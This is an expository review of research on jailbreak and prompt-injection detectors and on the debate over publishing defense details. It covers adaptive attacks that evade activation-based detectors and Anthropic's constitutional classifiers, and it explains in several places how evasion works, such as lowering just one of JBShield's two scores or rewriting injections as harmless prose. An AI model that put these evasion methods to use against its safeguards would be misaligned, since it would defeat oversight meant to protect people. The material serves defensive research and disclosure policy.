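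Most tests of activation detectors assume that the attacker can see the model's activations and the detector's parameters, which someone using a commercial chatbot through its website cannot. But if the model is open, anyone with the published method can compute the statistic that the detector uses. This is also true of some detectors that protect closed models, because they run on a small open model.

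Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four earlier detectors and their own, MTK, with each threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. They adapted the 2023 program that attaches gibberish to a harmful request, adding a separate evasion term for each detector.

| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary attack caught (Llama 2) | Adaptive attack caught (Llama 2) | Adaptive attack caught (Vicuna) |
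|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Whether activations lie inside a learned "safe" region | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, compared with those of known harmful requests | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | A small classifier on the last layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | Which known prompts are nearby in each layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

On Vicuna, another open model, the adaptive attacks got past all four earlier detectors every time, and 81 to 92% of them also made the model comply. The 2017 study of ten detectors would lead one to expect these results. If a statistic changes smoothly with the input and an attacker can compute it, the attacker can usually search for an input that lowers it.

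Zhang and colleagues did not vary the attacker's knowledge, but a retest of another detector, JBShield, gives an idea of how much it mattered. JBShield computes two scores from a prompt's activations, one for how toxic the request is and one for how much it resembles a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. Its designers reported that attacks modified to evade it had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B.

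Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that test because the original paper did not describe the attack in detail and its code was not public. They built their own attacks instead. One that targeted only the model's tendency to refuse succeeded 6% of the time, because JBShield flagged nearly all the prompts. When they also took JBShield's scores into account, the success rate rose to an average of 46%, ranging from 41% to 53% across setups. These percentages count only prompts for which the search produced a finished attack. Out of the 100 harmful requests they started with, the number of successes rose from 6 to 47 in the best setup.

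Knowing the detector therefore helped the attacker much more here than with MELON. One reason is that JBShield worked well against an attacker who ignored it, so evading it removed more protection. Another is that this attacker knew everything about it, including the thresholds, which a paper alone would not reveal, though the exact settings probably mattered little. Derya and Sunar changed the thresholds by recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples, and the attack still succeeded 44 to 64% of the time. The weakness was in the published rule, which flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so the attacker had to lower only one.

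Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested a simpler detector, a linear classifier that reads one layer of the model. To choose the layer, they took cases in which the model was about to obey an injection, replaced one layer's activations with the average from cases in which it had resisted, and checked whether it now refused. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, the replacement had little effect in the first 18 layers but changed the outcome about 90% of the time in layer 24. They concluded that layer 24 was a good place to look for attacks.

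The classifier at layer 24 caught every injection in the test, including ones disguised by unusual spelling or encoding. A classifier at layer 1 caught only 13% of those that replaced letters with numbers. But an adaptive attack with full access, aimed at the statistic the detector uses, cut the detection rate at layer 24 from 100% to 48%, and the injections still worked.

The same attack barely affected Protect AI's text classifier, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. If the two detectors missed attacks independently, together they would catch about 79%. But an attacker who knew about both could target both, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guard models combined.

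In one of Biswas's tests, changing attacks to evade one detector made them easier for others to detect. Biswas used a general-purpose language model as a judge and added text to each attack to try to persuade the judge that the attack was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. But the added text looked so much like an attack that the larger Prompt Guard model's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%, and that of Protect AI's detector fell from 68% to 19%. Combining different kinds of detector can therefore help most against attackers who know about only one of them.

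### Detectors that passed their designers' tests

MTK is the main exception in the table above. It compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. In every layer, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt has harmless neighbors in nearly every layer, while a jailbreak is closer to harmful prompts in some layers and to harmless ones in others. MTK flags this unusual pattern.

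Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK with three different evasion terms on Llama 2. By their estimate, at most 19% of the attacks both worked and escaped detection, compared with an average of 60% for the four older detectors on the same model. They got this figure by multiplying the share of attacks that worked by the share that MTK missed, which is correct only if the two are independent. They may not be, because the changes that hide an attack can also weaken it.

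A more serious problem is that the attack targeted only approximations of MTK's statistic, because sorting has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues consider the lack of a gradient part of what makes MTK robust, but Athalye and colleagues had used other methods to get past image defenses that made gradients useless. Nasr and colleagues used a search program that needs no gradients, and MTK's designers did not report testing it against that kind of attack.

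PIShield did even better in its designers' test. Like the detector Wen and colleagues built, it is a linear classifier on the activations of one layer, but Zou and colleagues trained it to recognize whether a text contains an instruction. They chose this signal because an injection has to be an instruction to achieve its purpose, while an email or a web page usually consists of information. They acknowledge that PIShield may therefore flag a harmless email that asks its recipient to do something.

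In ordinary tests, PIShield missed 1.4% of injections and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts. Against an adaptive attack with full access, it missed between 0 and 2%. Zou and colleagues suggest that wording that makes the model obey an injected instruction also makes the instruction easier to recognize.

That may be true, but the test was small. It used 100 examples from each of four collections and stopped each search after 100 steps, while Derya and Sunar allowed 600 and Zhang and colleagues 1,000. Zou and colleagues also did not report how often the adapted injections worked. If few did, the search may have been too weak to achieve either aim. The similar classifier at layer 24 missed about half of the adapted injections, so this type of design is not automatically safe.

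Derya and Sunar proposed replacing JBShield with RTV, which they tested more thoroughly. RTV measures similarity to a refusal in three layers at each of the last five tokens. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers don't resemble those of either ordinary harmless requests or plainly harmful ones. RTV caught all 164 attacks built to evade JBShield. The best new attack, designed with full knowledge of RTV, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps.

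Most of those searches reached the 600-step limit, but the successful ones took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a higher limit would have raised the success rate only a little. Derya and Sunar did not test attackers who can alter a model's embeddings directly, a method that had defeated similar detectors in earlier work. RTV also caught only 58% of the jailbreaks from PAIR, a program that writes fluent prompts and was not designed to evade RTV. The 7% therefore applies to one kind of attack, and an attacker might succeed more often with a method that doesn't try to evade RTV.

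JBShield and Data Sentinel had also passed their designers' adaptive tests before outsiders evaded them, as had many earlier image defenses. When designers test their own detector, a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because they have no reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The fall to 48% that Wen and colleagues found in their own classifier is therefore more informative than PIShield's near-perfect result. Wen and colleagues recommended using the classifier only as an additional signal, not as a standalone defense.

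Zhang and colleagues defeated older detectors and presented a new one in the same paper, as did Derya and Sunar. Even if they tried to be fair, they had an incentive to attack their rivals' detectors harder than their own. Outsiders would have to attack MTK, RTV and PIShield just as hard to show whether these detectors are stronger.

### The cost of evasion

Designers often hope that an attack that evades their detector will no longer work, and tests of MTK show how this can happen. Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the weight of one evasion term until it dominated the search. MTK's detection rate fell to 29%, but the share of attacks that made the model comply also fell, from 62% at the lowest weight to 21%. Attacks on RTV faced a similar conflict, because making the model comply changed the same activations that had to look normal.

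Evasion usually took less effort for prompt injections. The search program in the twelve-defense study needed a median of 13 attempts to find a working injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, 21 with PromptGuard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude the scenarios in which it never succeeded, which were most common with PIGuard. When it did succeed, it typically needed only a few dozen attempts, which even a person could manage.

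Rewriting an injection to look harmless can also take little effort. Biswas had a language model rewrite injections as innocuous prose, without access to the detectors' internals, and the detectors' miss rates rose to nearly 100%. Some of the rewritten injections still worked when Biswas tested them, most often in the category that Biswas considered the most dangerous. An injection can be a polite request in ordinary language, so disguising it may not remove anything it needs to work.

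## The arguments for open and for secret defenses

Publishing a detector helps attackers, but it may also help defenders find and repair its weaknesses. Since 2002, computer scientists, lawyers and economists have asked which effect is larger. Most of them considered software flaws, which a programmer can usually fix, so their answers may not apply to detection statistics.

### Anderson's equal-benefit argument

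Supporters of open-source software said that publishing code lets more people find flaws, and opponents said that attackers can read it too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that the two effects cancel out under standard assumptions about software testing.

Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so the remaining ones get harder and harder to find. After long testing and repair, the probability that the next test causes a security failure is roughly

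E ≈ K / t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This slows attackers down, but it also makes the defenders' testing only 1/λ as effective if their testers can't see the code either. The probability is then

K / (λ · t/λ) = K / t

which is the same as before. For example, let K be 1 and let the testers run 10,000 tests. If secrecy makes flaws five times harder to find, those tests achieve only as much as 2,000 tests of an open system. An attacker who could see the code would succeed about once in 2,000 tries. One who can't needs five times as many, which brings the figure back to 10,000.

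*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) says the result holds only under certain conditions. The system must have many independent flaws, testers must find them at random, and the vendor must fix each one immediately. Anderson meant the theorem to draw attention to cases where these conditions fail. Detection statistics are such a case. For example, a perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreaks, which is a single weakness that many attacks share and that no change of threshold fixes.

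One of Anderson's examples shows what can happen when flaws are related. For about 20 years, banks had protected cash card PINs with special processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had examined. The first published attacks appeared in late 2000. Researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Supporters of secrecy can cite the 20 years without published attacks, while opponents can cite the many weaknesses that went unnoticed during that time.

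Attackers also have an advantage when a system has very many rare flaws. Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one and will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses is only 0.1%. Similarly, if countless inputs can evade a detector, retraining it on the few that researchers find may not help much.

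### After a software flaw becomes public

Anderson reported in 2005 that most attacks over computer networks used flaws that were already public and had fixes available. Publication therefore seems to have helped attackers, although some of them might have found the flaws anyway. The attacks worked because many people had not installed the fixes. Anderson wrote that the pattern of attacks would have changed radically if everyone had installed them immediately.

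Fixing a flaw involves delays at every stage. A 1985 study found that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson recalled giving one vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. In Anderson's experience, many vendors kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. Customers may also have good reason to postpone an update, because it can break something they depend on.

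Researchers disagreed about how soon to disclose flaws. Rescorla found that discovering and fixing flaws hardly reduced the number that remained, and concluded that researchers should delay disclosure. Arora, Telang and Xu wanted either faster disclosure or more liability for vendors. The usual compromise today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay.

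Delaying disclosure of a software flaw gives the developer time to prepare a fix. Delaying publication of a detection statistic helps only if the developer has something better to switch to. Otherwise, the developer may have to choose between keeping a statistic that attackers know how to evade and lowering the threshold, which adds false alarms. Unlike a known software flaw, though, a weak detector is still of some use to its owner because it can stop careless attackers.

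### When attackers learn more than defenders

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) wrote that computer security experts hold that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies hold that loose lips sink ships. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire traced the disagreement to different assumptions, including how much an attacker learns from each attack. An army hides where its land mines are because it would learn little from outsiders by publishing their location. The makers of open-source software, however, can expect outsiders to improve the code, and they would struggle to keep its flaws secret anyway.

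Secrecy helps some detectors more than others. Senders who can see a spam filter's verdicts learn a lot about it from every message, so keeping its design secret adds less protection. Swire thought secrecy helped a great deal in surveillance, and an intrusion detector that silently alerts an administrator is a form of surveillance. Publishing how it works is riskier, because an intruder may have no other way to find out.

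Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the balance is different for AI. In 2019 OpenAI had temporarily withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics had cited the benefits of openness in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this argument relied too much on a comparison with software flaws, for which a fix is often ready within weeks and can be installed automatically over the internet.

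Their framework starts with the questions of whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a finding but couldn't discover it themselves. Someone who writes a role-play jailbreak by hand gains nothing from a paper about perplexity filters, and a malware author who can run a packing detector doesn't need the paper behind it. But an intruder who wants to match PAYL's byte statistics benefits from knowing the algorithm.

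Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers ask which decision about publishing they would want the whole field to make. They rejected the excuse researchers often give, that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. The DarkSide case shows why the whole field's decision matters, since one team's silence achieved little once another company announced the same discovery.

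The framework's factors for defenders are whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to distribute. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and someone would have had to do that by hand in every building. By contrast, a company can replace a detector on its own server for everyone at once, but it may have nothing better to install.

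Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were mostly concerned with tools that attackers could misuse, such as text generators, and left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. But they noted that attackers can use the design of a detection system to avoid it. The developers of Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, had found that if they discarded the articles their detector recognized, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

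Hall and colleagues put more weight on the indirect effects of secrecy. They argued that it tends to produce weaker designs, partly because fewer people can find problems and learn from them. They recommended that AI developers invite outside scrutiny and protect people who report problems, as much of the software industry has gradually learned to do.

Hall and colleagues identified a difficulty with metrics, the numbers that an AI system optimizes or uses to make decisions. Once people know that a metric has consequences for them, they try to influence it, and it becomes less informative. Hall and colleagues knew of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public. Intrusion detectors seem to be such a system, since researchers have studied how to imitate the behavior they classify as normal since at least 2001. Hall and colleagues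 still saw important benefits in disclosing metrics, because nobody can fully understand a system without knowing what it measures.

### Park and Park's model

Much of this debate rested on experience and anecdotes. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) set out to support the case for openness using game theory. One of them also worked on the paper by Hall and colleagues.

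Their model has good and bad searchers, who look for flaws in computer systems. A good searcher reports a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while a bad one exploits it or sells it to someone who will. Each searcher picks one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one has a cost, because the searcher has to work out how it operates or risk a lawsuit. The first to find a flaw wins the system. If several searchers examine the same one, searcher i wins with probability

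pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the searcher's skill, w turns skill into a weight, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. With equal skill, each of n searchers has a chance of 1/n. Bad searchers tend to gain more from winning, since crime can pay far better than rewards for reporting flaws.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight good searchers and two bad ones are equally skilled. One good and one bad searcher would each gain $100,000 from finding a flaw first, and the other eight would each gain $10,000. There is one open and one closed system, and examining the closed one costs $20,000.

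The eight searchers with the lower reward choose the open system because searching the closed one would cost them more than they could win. The other two do better in the closed system, where each has a 50% chance of winning $100,000 and an expected gain of $30,000 after costs. If either switched to the open system, they would be one of nine searchers there and could expect only about $11,000. Nobody can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

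| System | Good searchers | Bad searchers | Chance that a bad searcher wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Closed | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The extra effort of searching a closed system keeps out searchers who have little to gain, and most of those are good. Park and Park proved that, in general, if somebody finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be a bad searcher in a closed system than in an open one. With enough searchers, a bad searcher is also more likely overall to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system.

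They estimated how many searchers that takes when a fifth of them are bad. An average of six was enough under the most favorable assumptions they tried, and fewer than 60 were enough in most cases. In the least favorable case, where good and bad searchers had nearly the same rewards, the estimate was 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower.

The result assumes that good and bad searchers have the same range of skills, that there are enough of them that somebody will probably examine the closed system, and that the system is worth examining. In the simplest version, with two searchers, the proof requires the bad searcher's reward to be at least twice the cost. If the cost is higher, both may ignore the closed system, in which case secrecy works.

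Park and Park also acknowledged a problem with assuming that open systems cost nothing to examine, which their proof requires for at least some good searchers, however few. If examining the open system in the example cost everyone $1,500, only six of the eight searchers would still find it worthwhile. If the bad searcher were one of the six, their chance of winning would rise from 12.5% to about 17%. As the number of potential searchers grows, only those with larger and larger rewards examine either system, and the mix of good and bad searchers may become the same in both. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer with realistic numbers of searchers, but they have not proved it.

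### Weaknesses without a fix

The model ends when someone finds a flaw. Park and Park count the outcome as good for security if a well-intentioned searcher finds the flaw first, because the owner can then fix it. For a detection statistic, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the owner can fix the flaw.

To extend the example, suppose that a good searcher who wins always publishes the weakness, and that attackers use it unless the owner finds a working fix. The table shows how often attackers end up with a working attack.

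| Chance that a fix works | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The open system's advantage shrinks as fixes become less likely, and it disappears when there is no fix. The choice then depends on how long each system lasts, which the model doesn't cover. A detector that is hard to examine will probably last longer, so secrecy may be the better choice in that case.

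Researchers did choose open targets, as Park and Park would predict. Wagner and Soto chose pH because they could get its code, and Lei and colleagues passed over phishing detectors that were unavailable or showed no score. It is less clear that criminals prefer closed targets. Malware authors evaded entropy checks that anyone could download, presumably because so many analysts used them.

AI may weaken the assumption about fixes even for ordinary software. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than human developers can check and repair them, leaving a growing backlog. They argue that this could strengthen their result, because good searchers would have less reason to report flaws that nobody fixes. But a report also does less for security if the flaw isn't fixed, and their model doesn't include that effect.

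### Hiding a rule from the people it judges

Another line of research, strategic classification, deals with people who change their behavior to get a favorable decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to improve their credit scores. Most of this work assumed that people know the decision rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they have to guess it from the decisions other people received.

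They defined the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the actual rule and f̂ is the rule people believe is in use. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to their guess, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the owner would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

A small wrong guess can cause many wrong decisions. In an example with invented numbers, applicants with a true score of 50 or more repay their loans. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points through tricks that don't make them more likely to repay, so a bank that expects this sets its threshold at 60. If the bank publishes the threshold, everyone between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan. Applicants below 50 can't reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

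Now suppose that the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants think it is 58, two points too low. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores only to 58, those between 58 and 60 do nothing, and the bank rejects them all, losing every good customer between 50 and 60. If applicants instead think the threshold is 62, those between 50 and 52 give up because they believe it is out of reach, and the bank loses only them.

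Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy hurts the owner when the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the error rate of the published rule. They also tested the effect on 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper, using simulated applicants who learned from examples of past decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples, and by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants lost an approval they would have received under a published rule. Secrecy especially disadvantaged applicants with few social connections, because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

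Secrecy can also help the owner in this model, and for many detectors that is more likely. Ghalme and colleagues showed that whenever secrecy changes somebody's outcome, it turns an approval into a rejection. That is a mistake if the person is a qualified borrower, but it helps the owner if the person is an attacker who would otherwise have evaded the detector. In the example, secrecy makes the bank lose only good customers because its rule already keeps out unqualified applicants, even when they know the rule. Few published detectors can keep out all attackers who know how they work.

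Harmless chatbot users also rarely need to adjust their prompts to get past a filter, so they lose little by not knowing how it works. Companies that send newsletters are more like the loan applicants, because they may have to change their messages to stay out of spam folders. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) draws a similar distinction for rules that involve random choices. Hiding those choices helps against a pure adversary, but revealing them can help when the two sides' interests partly overlap.

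Keeping a rule secret and changing it often can cause further mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modeled people who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next newer one. In some situations, the rule owner's worst-case number of mistakes is about 1/(1 − γ) times as high as with a published rule, or about ten times if γ is 0.9. It can be higher still if people with many different characteristics can make themselves look the same. This result assumes that some fixed rule would make no mistakes if people knew it. Such a rule may not exist if attackers can evade every available rule.

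### The best case for each side

Secrecy makes the most sense for a detector that runs on its owner's server, gives senders no feedback and measures something that has no good substitute. Attackers can't practice on it, harmless users don't have to adapt to it, and outside reviewers couldn't suggest a fix. Supporters of openness can reply that many detectors don't meet these conditions. Even when one does, its owner may not find out that it has stopped working, because attacks that evade it don't trigger an alarm.

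Openness can also help when no fix exists. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and public bodies used to release "anonymized" personal data, including Netflix viewing histories. Experts had expressed doubts, but organizations took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in the published data. Nobody has since found a perfect way to anonymize data, but organizations now seem less willing to publish data that would cause harm if people in it were identified. Similarly, buyers of a detector are better off knowing that it misses most attacks, even if no better one is available.

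A supporter of secrecy might answer that outsiders can measure how well a detector works without knowing its method, as Karr and colleagues did with two commercial detectors of machine-written text. Owners can also show the design to selected reviewers in confidence. But tests without the design can make a detector look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON, for example, succeeded more often when they used MELON's paper and code. Confidential reviewers can avoid this problem, but the public has to trust the owner's choice of reviewers.

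That trust may be misplaced, because owners often have other reasons for secrecy. Swire later distinguished security from the wish to keep trade secrets from competitors, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that secrecy can hide bias and careless work, so people who benefit from secrecy are likely to exaggerate the risk that others will game the system. This is a reason to ask for evidence of the risk, though it doesn't show that the risk is small in a particular case.

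Some researchers have studied partial disclosure. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a model in which the owner releases information about a rule gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass without unqualified people learning enough to cheat. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) suggests that regulators limit how vague an owner may be and let the owner choose within that limit. Both ideas suit loans and admissions, where honest applicants need to know what to do. They are harder to apply to a jailbreak filter, because honest users rarely need the information and attackers can read whatever the owner releases.

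## What AI developers disclose about their defenses, and what the law requires

AI developers typically publish an outline of how a safeguard works and how well it did in tests, but keep the classifier itself private. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its safeguards against weapons-related requests in two long papers, so it is fairly easy to see what it chose to reveal.

### Constitutional classifiers

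*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is generated. After each token, the second model estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

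The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample prompts and answers for each rule. Anthropic then has them translated, reworded and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the guard models on the results. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the guard models reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the guard models, whereas the owner of a perplexity filter can do little except move the threshold.

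The paper includes the full constitutions and the templates for the classifiers' instructions, but Sharma and colleagues left out certain details "to preserve system security". The table compares this disclosure with disclosure about two other kinds of safeguard, using the scale from the first section.

| Item | Constitutional classifiers | OpenAI's biology monitor (2025) | Open guard models, such as Meta's Prompt Guard |
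|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Published, minus some details | Outline only | Published |
| Training data | Rules and procedure, but not the examples | Broad categories of content | Described in general terms |
| Parameters | Withheld | Withheld | Free to download |
| Threshold | Given only as a rate of refusals | Withheld | Each user chooses one |
| Live scores | Withheld | Withheld | Anyone can compute them |

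In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The company explained that the agent's monitor uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model to decide whether an answer falls into a prohibited category.

Open guard models give attackers the most information, but outsiders can also check them. Because three such detectors were available to download, Biswas could show that they missed most of the odd instructions hidden in documents.

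In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model whose parameters are public. Each company that uses it writes its own policy, which the model reads along with the text it is checking. The company can keep this policy secret, a little like the key in a keyed detector. It is probably a weak key, because companies tend to prohibit much the same things and an attacker can guess most of them.

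### Paying people to break the classifiers

Before publishing the paper, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all prohibited questions in a subject. A few days after the paper appeared, the company opened a newer version to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports the results of both tests.

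| | Bounty before publication | Public challenge after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got past every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |

One report in the bounty seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. No one got past the public version in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

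These results don't show that publishing the paper helped the attackers. The public version was less strict than the prototype, which had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The challenge also had fewer questions, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. One of the most successful strategies targeted the classifier that checks Claude's answers. The paper had described this classifier, but anyone who saw an answer stop halfway could have guessed that something was checking it.

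Anthropic argued that real attackers would have a harder time than participants in the challenge. Somebody trying to make a weapon has no grader and can check an answer only by following the instructions. Anthropic can also investigate users who keep triggering the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers when it finds a weakness. It left them unchanged for the whole week of the challenge, so the challenge was a fair test of one fixed set of classifiers but not of how quickly Anthropic can repair them.

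The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal of finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, because he thought one that worked on only some would also have revealed concerning gaps. No participant in the bounty got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than six of the questions, but six such answers could still contain a good deal of harmful information. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because a person without training would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. This is reasonable for novices, but an expert who is missing one step may need only one answer.

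OpenAI also ran a bounty for its biology safeguards in 2025, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions. Only approved applicants could take part, and they had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Such a program can find weaknesses without revealing them to other attackers, but the public learns only what the company decides to report.

### Publishing a weakness along with its replacement

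By January 2026 Anthropic had found serious weaknesses in the first design, and it published them together with a new design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explained that attackers could exploit the fact that each classifier saw only half of the exchange. Evading the classifiers this way made the model's answers worse: on a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The researchers were still concerned, because the gap between those two scores suggested that attackers could find a version that reduced accuracy less.

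The new classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic also tried a setup that uses less computation, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries |
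|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The new designs look about twice as strong. Four attacks on the first design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the single-stage replacement worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. Part of the difference could be chance, because so few attacks succeeded.

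The final version adds a linear classifier, similar to PIShield, that reads Claude's activations. Cunningham and colleagues published the formula, including how it averages scores over neighboring tokens. Unlike the detectors that Zhang and colleagues defeated, this one runs on a closed model. Claude's activations and the classifier's parameters are secret, so an attacker who knows the formula still can't compute the score.

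Cunningham and colleagues also described thresholds without giving the scores. They set one threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Readers can use these rates to judge how many users false alarms might affect, while attackers learn almost nothing they could use.

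In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the bounty for the two-stage version had also produced no universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a footnote, experts working outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't explain how they did it, but a customer deciding how far to trust the classifiers needs the method less than the knowledge that the attack is possible and roughly how hard it was.

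Waiting to publish a weakness until a replacement defense is ready gives attackers less time to use it, but only if the owner knows about the weakness. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and that it revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Outsiders might not have noticed the gap either, but they had little chance to look for it.

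### What California and the EU require

California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called it a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part.

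Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. If attackers got past a safeguard and caused such an incident, the state would find out, but other companies with a similar safeguard might not.

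The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models and its safeguards. They also publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, but they can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard if disclosed.

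Neither set of rules requires a company to publish a detection statistic, and both would let it redact one. The code's exception for safeguards is more precise because it directly addresses the worry that publication leads to evasion. Both sets of rules also allow redactions for commercial reasons, so a reader who finds a gap in a published report may have to take the company's word that security was the reason.

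### Evidence that only the assessor sees

Another compromise is to show the evidence to an assessor who publishes only conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had previously reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with less access.

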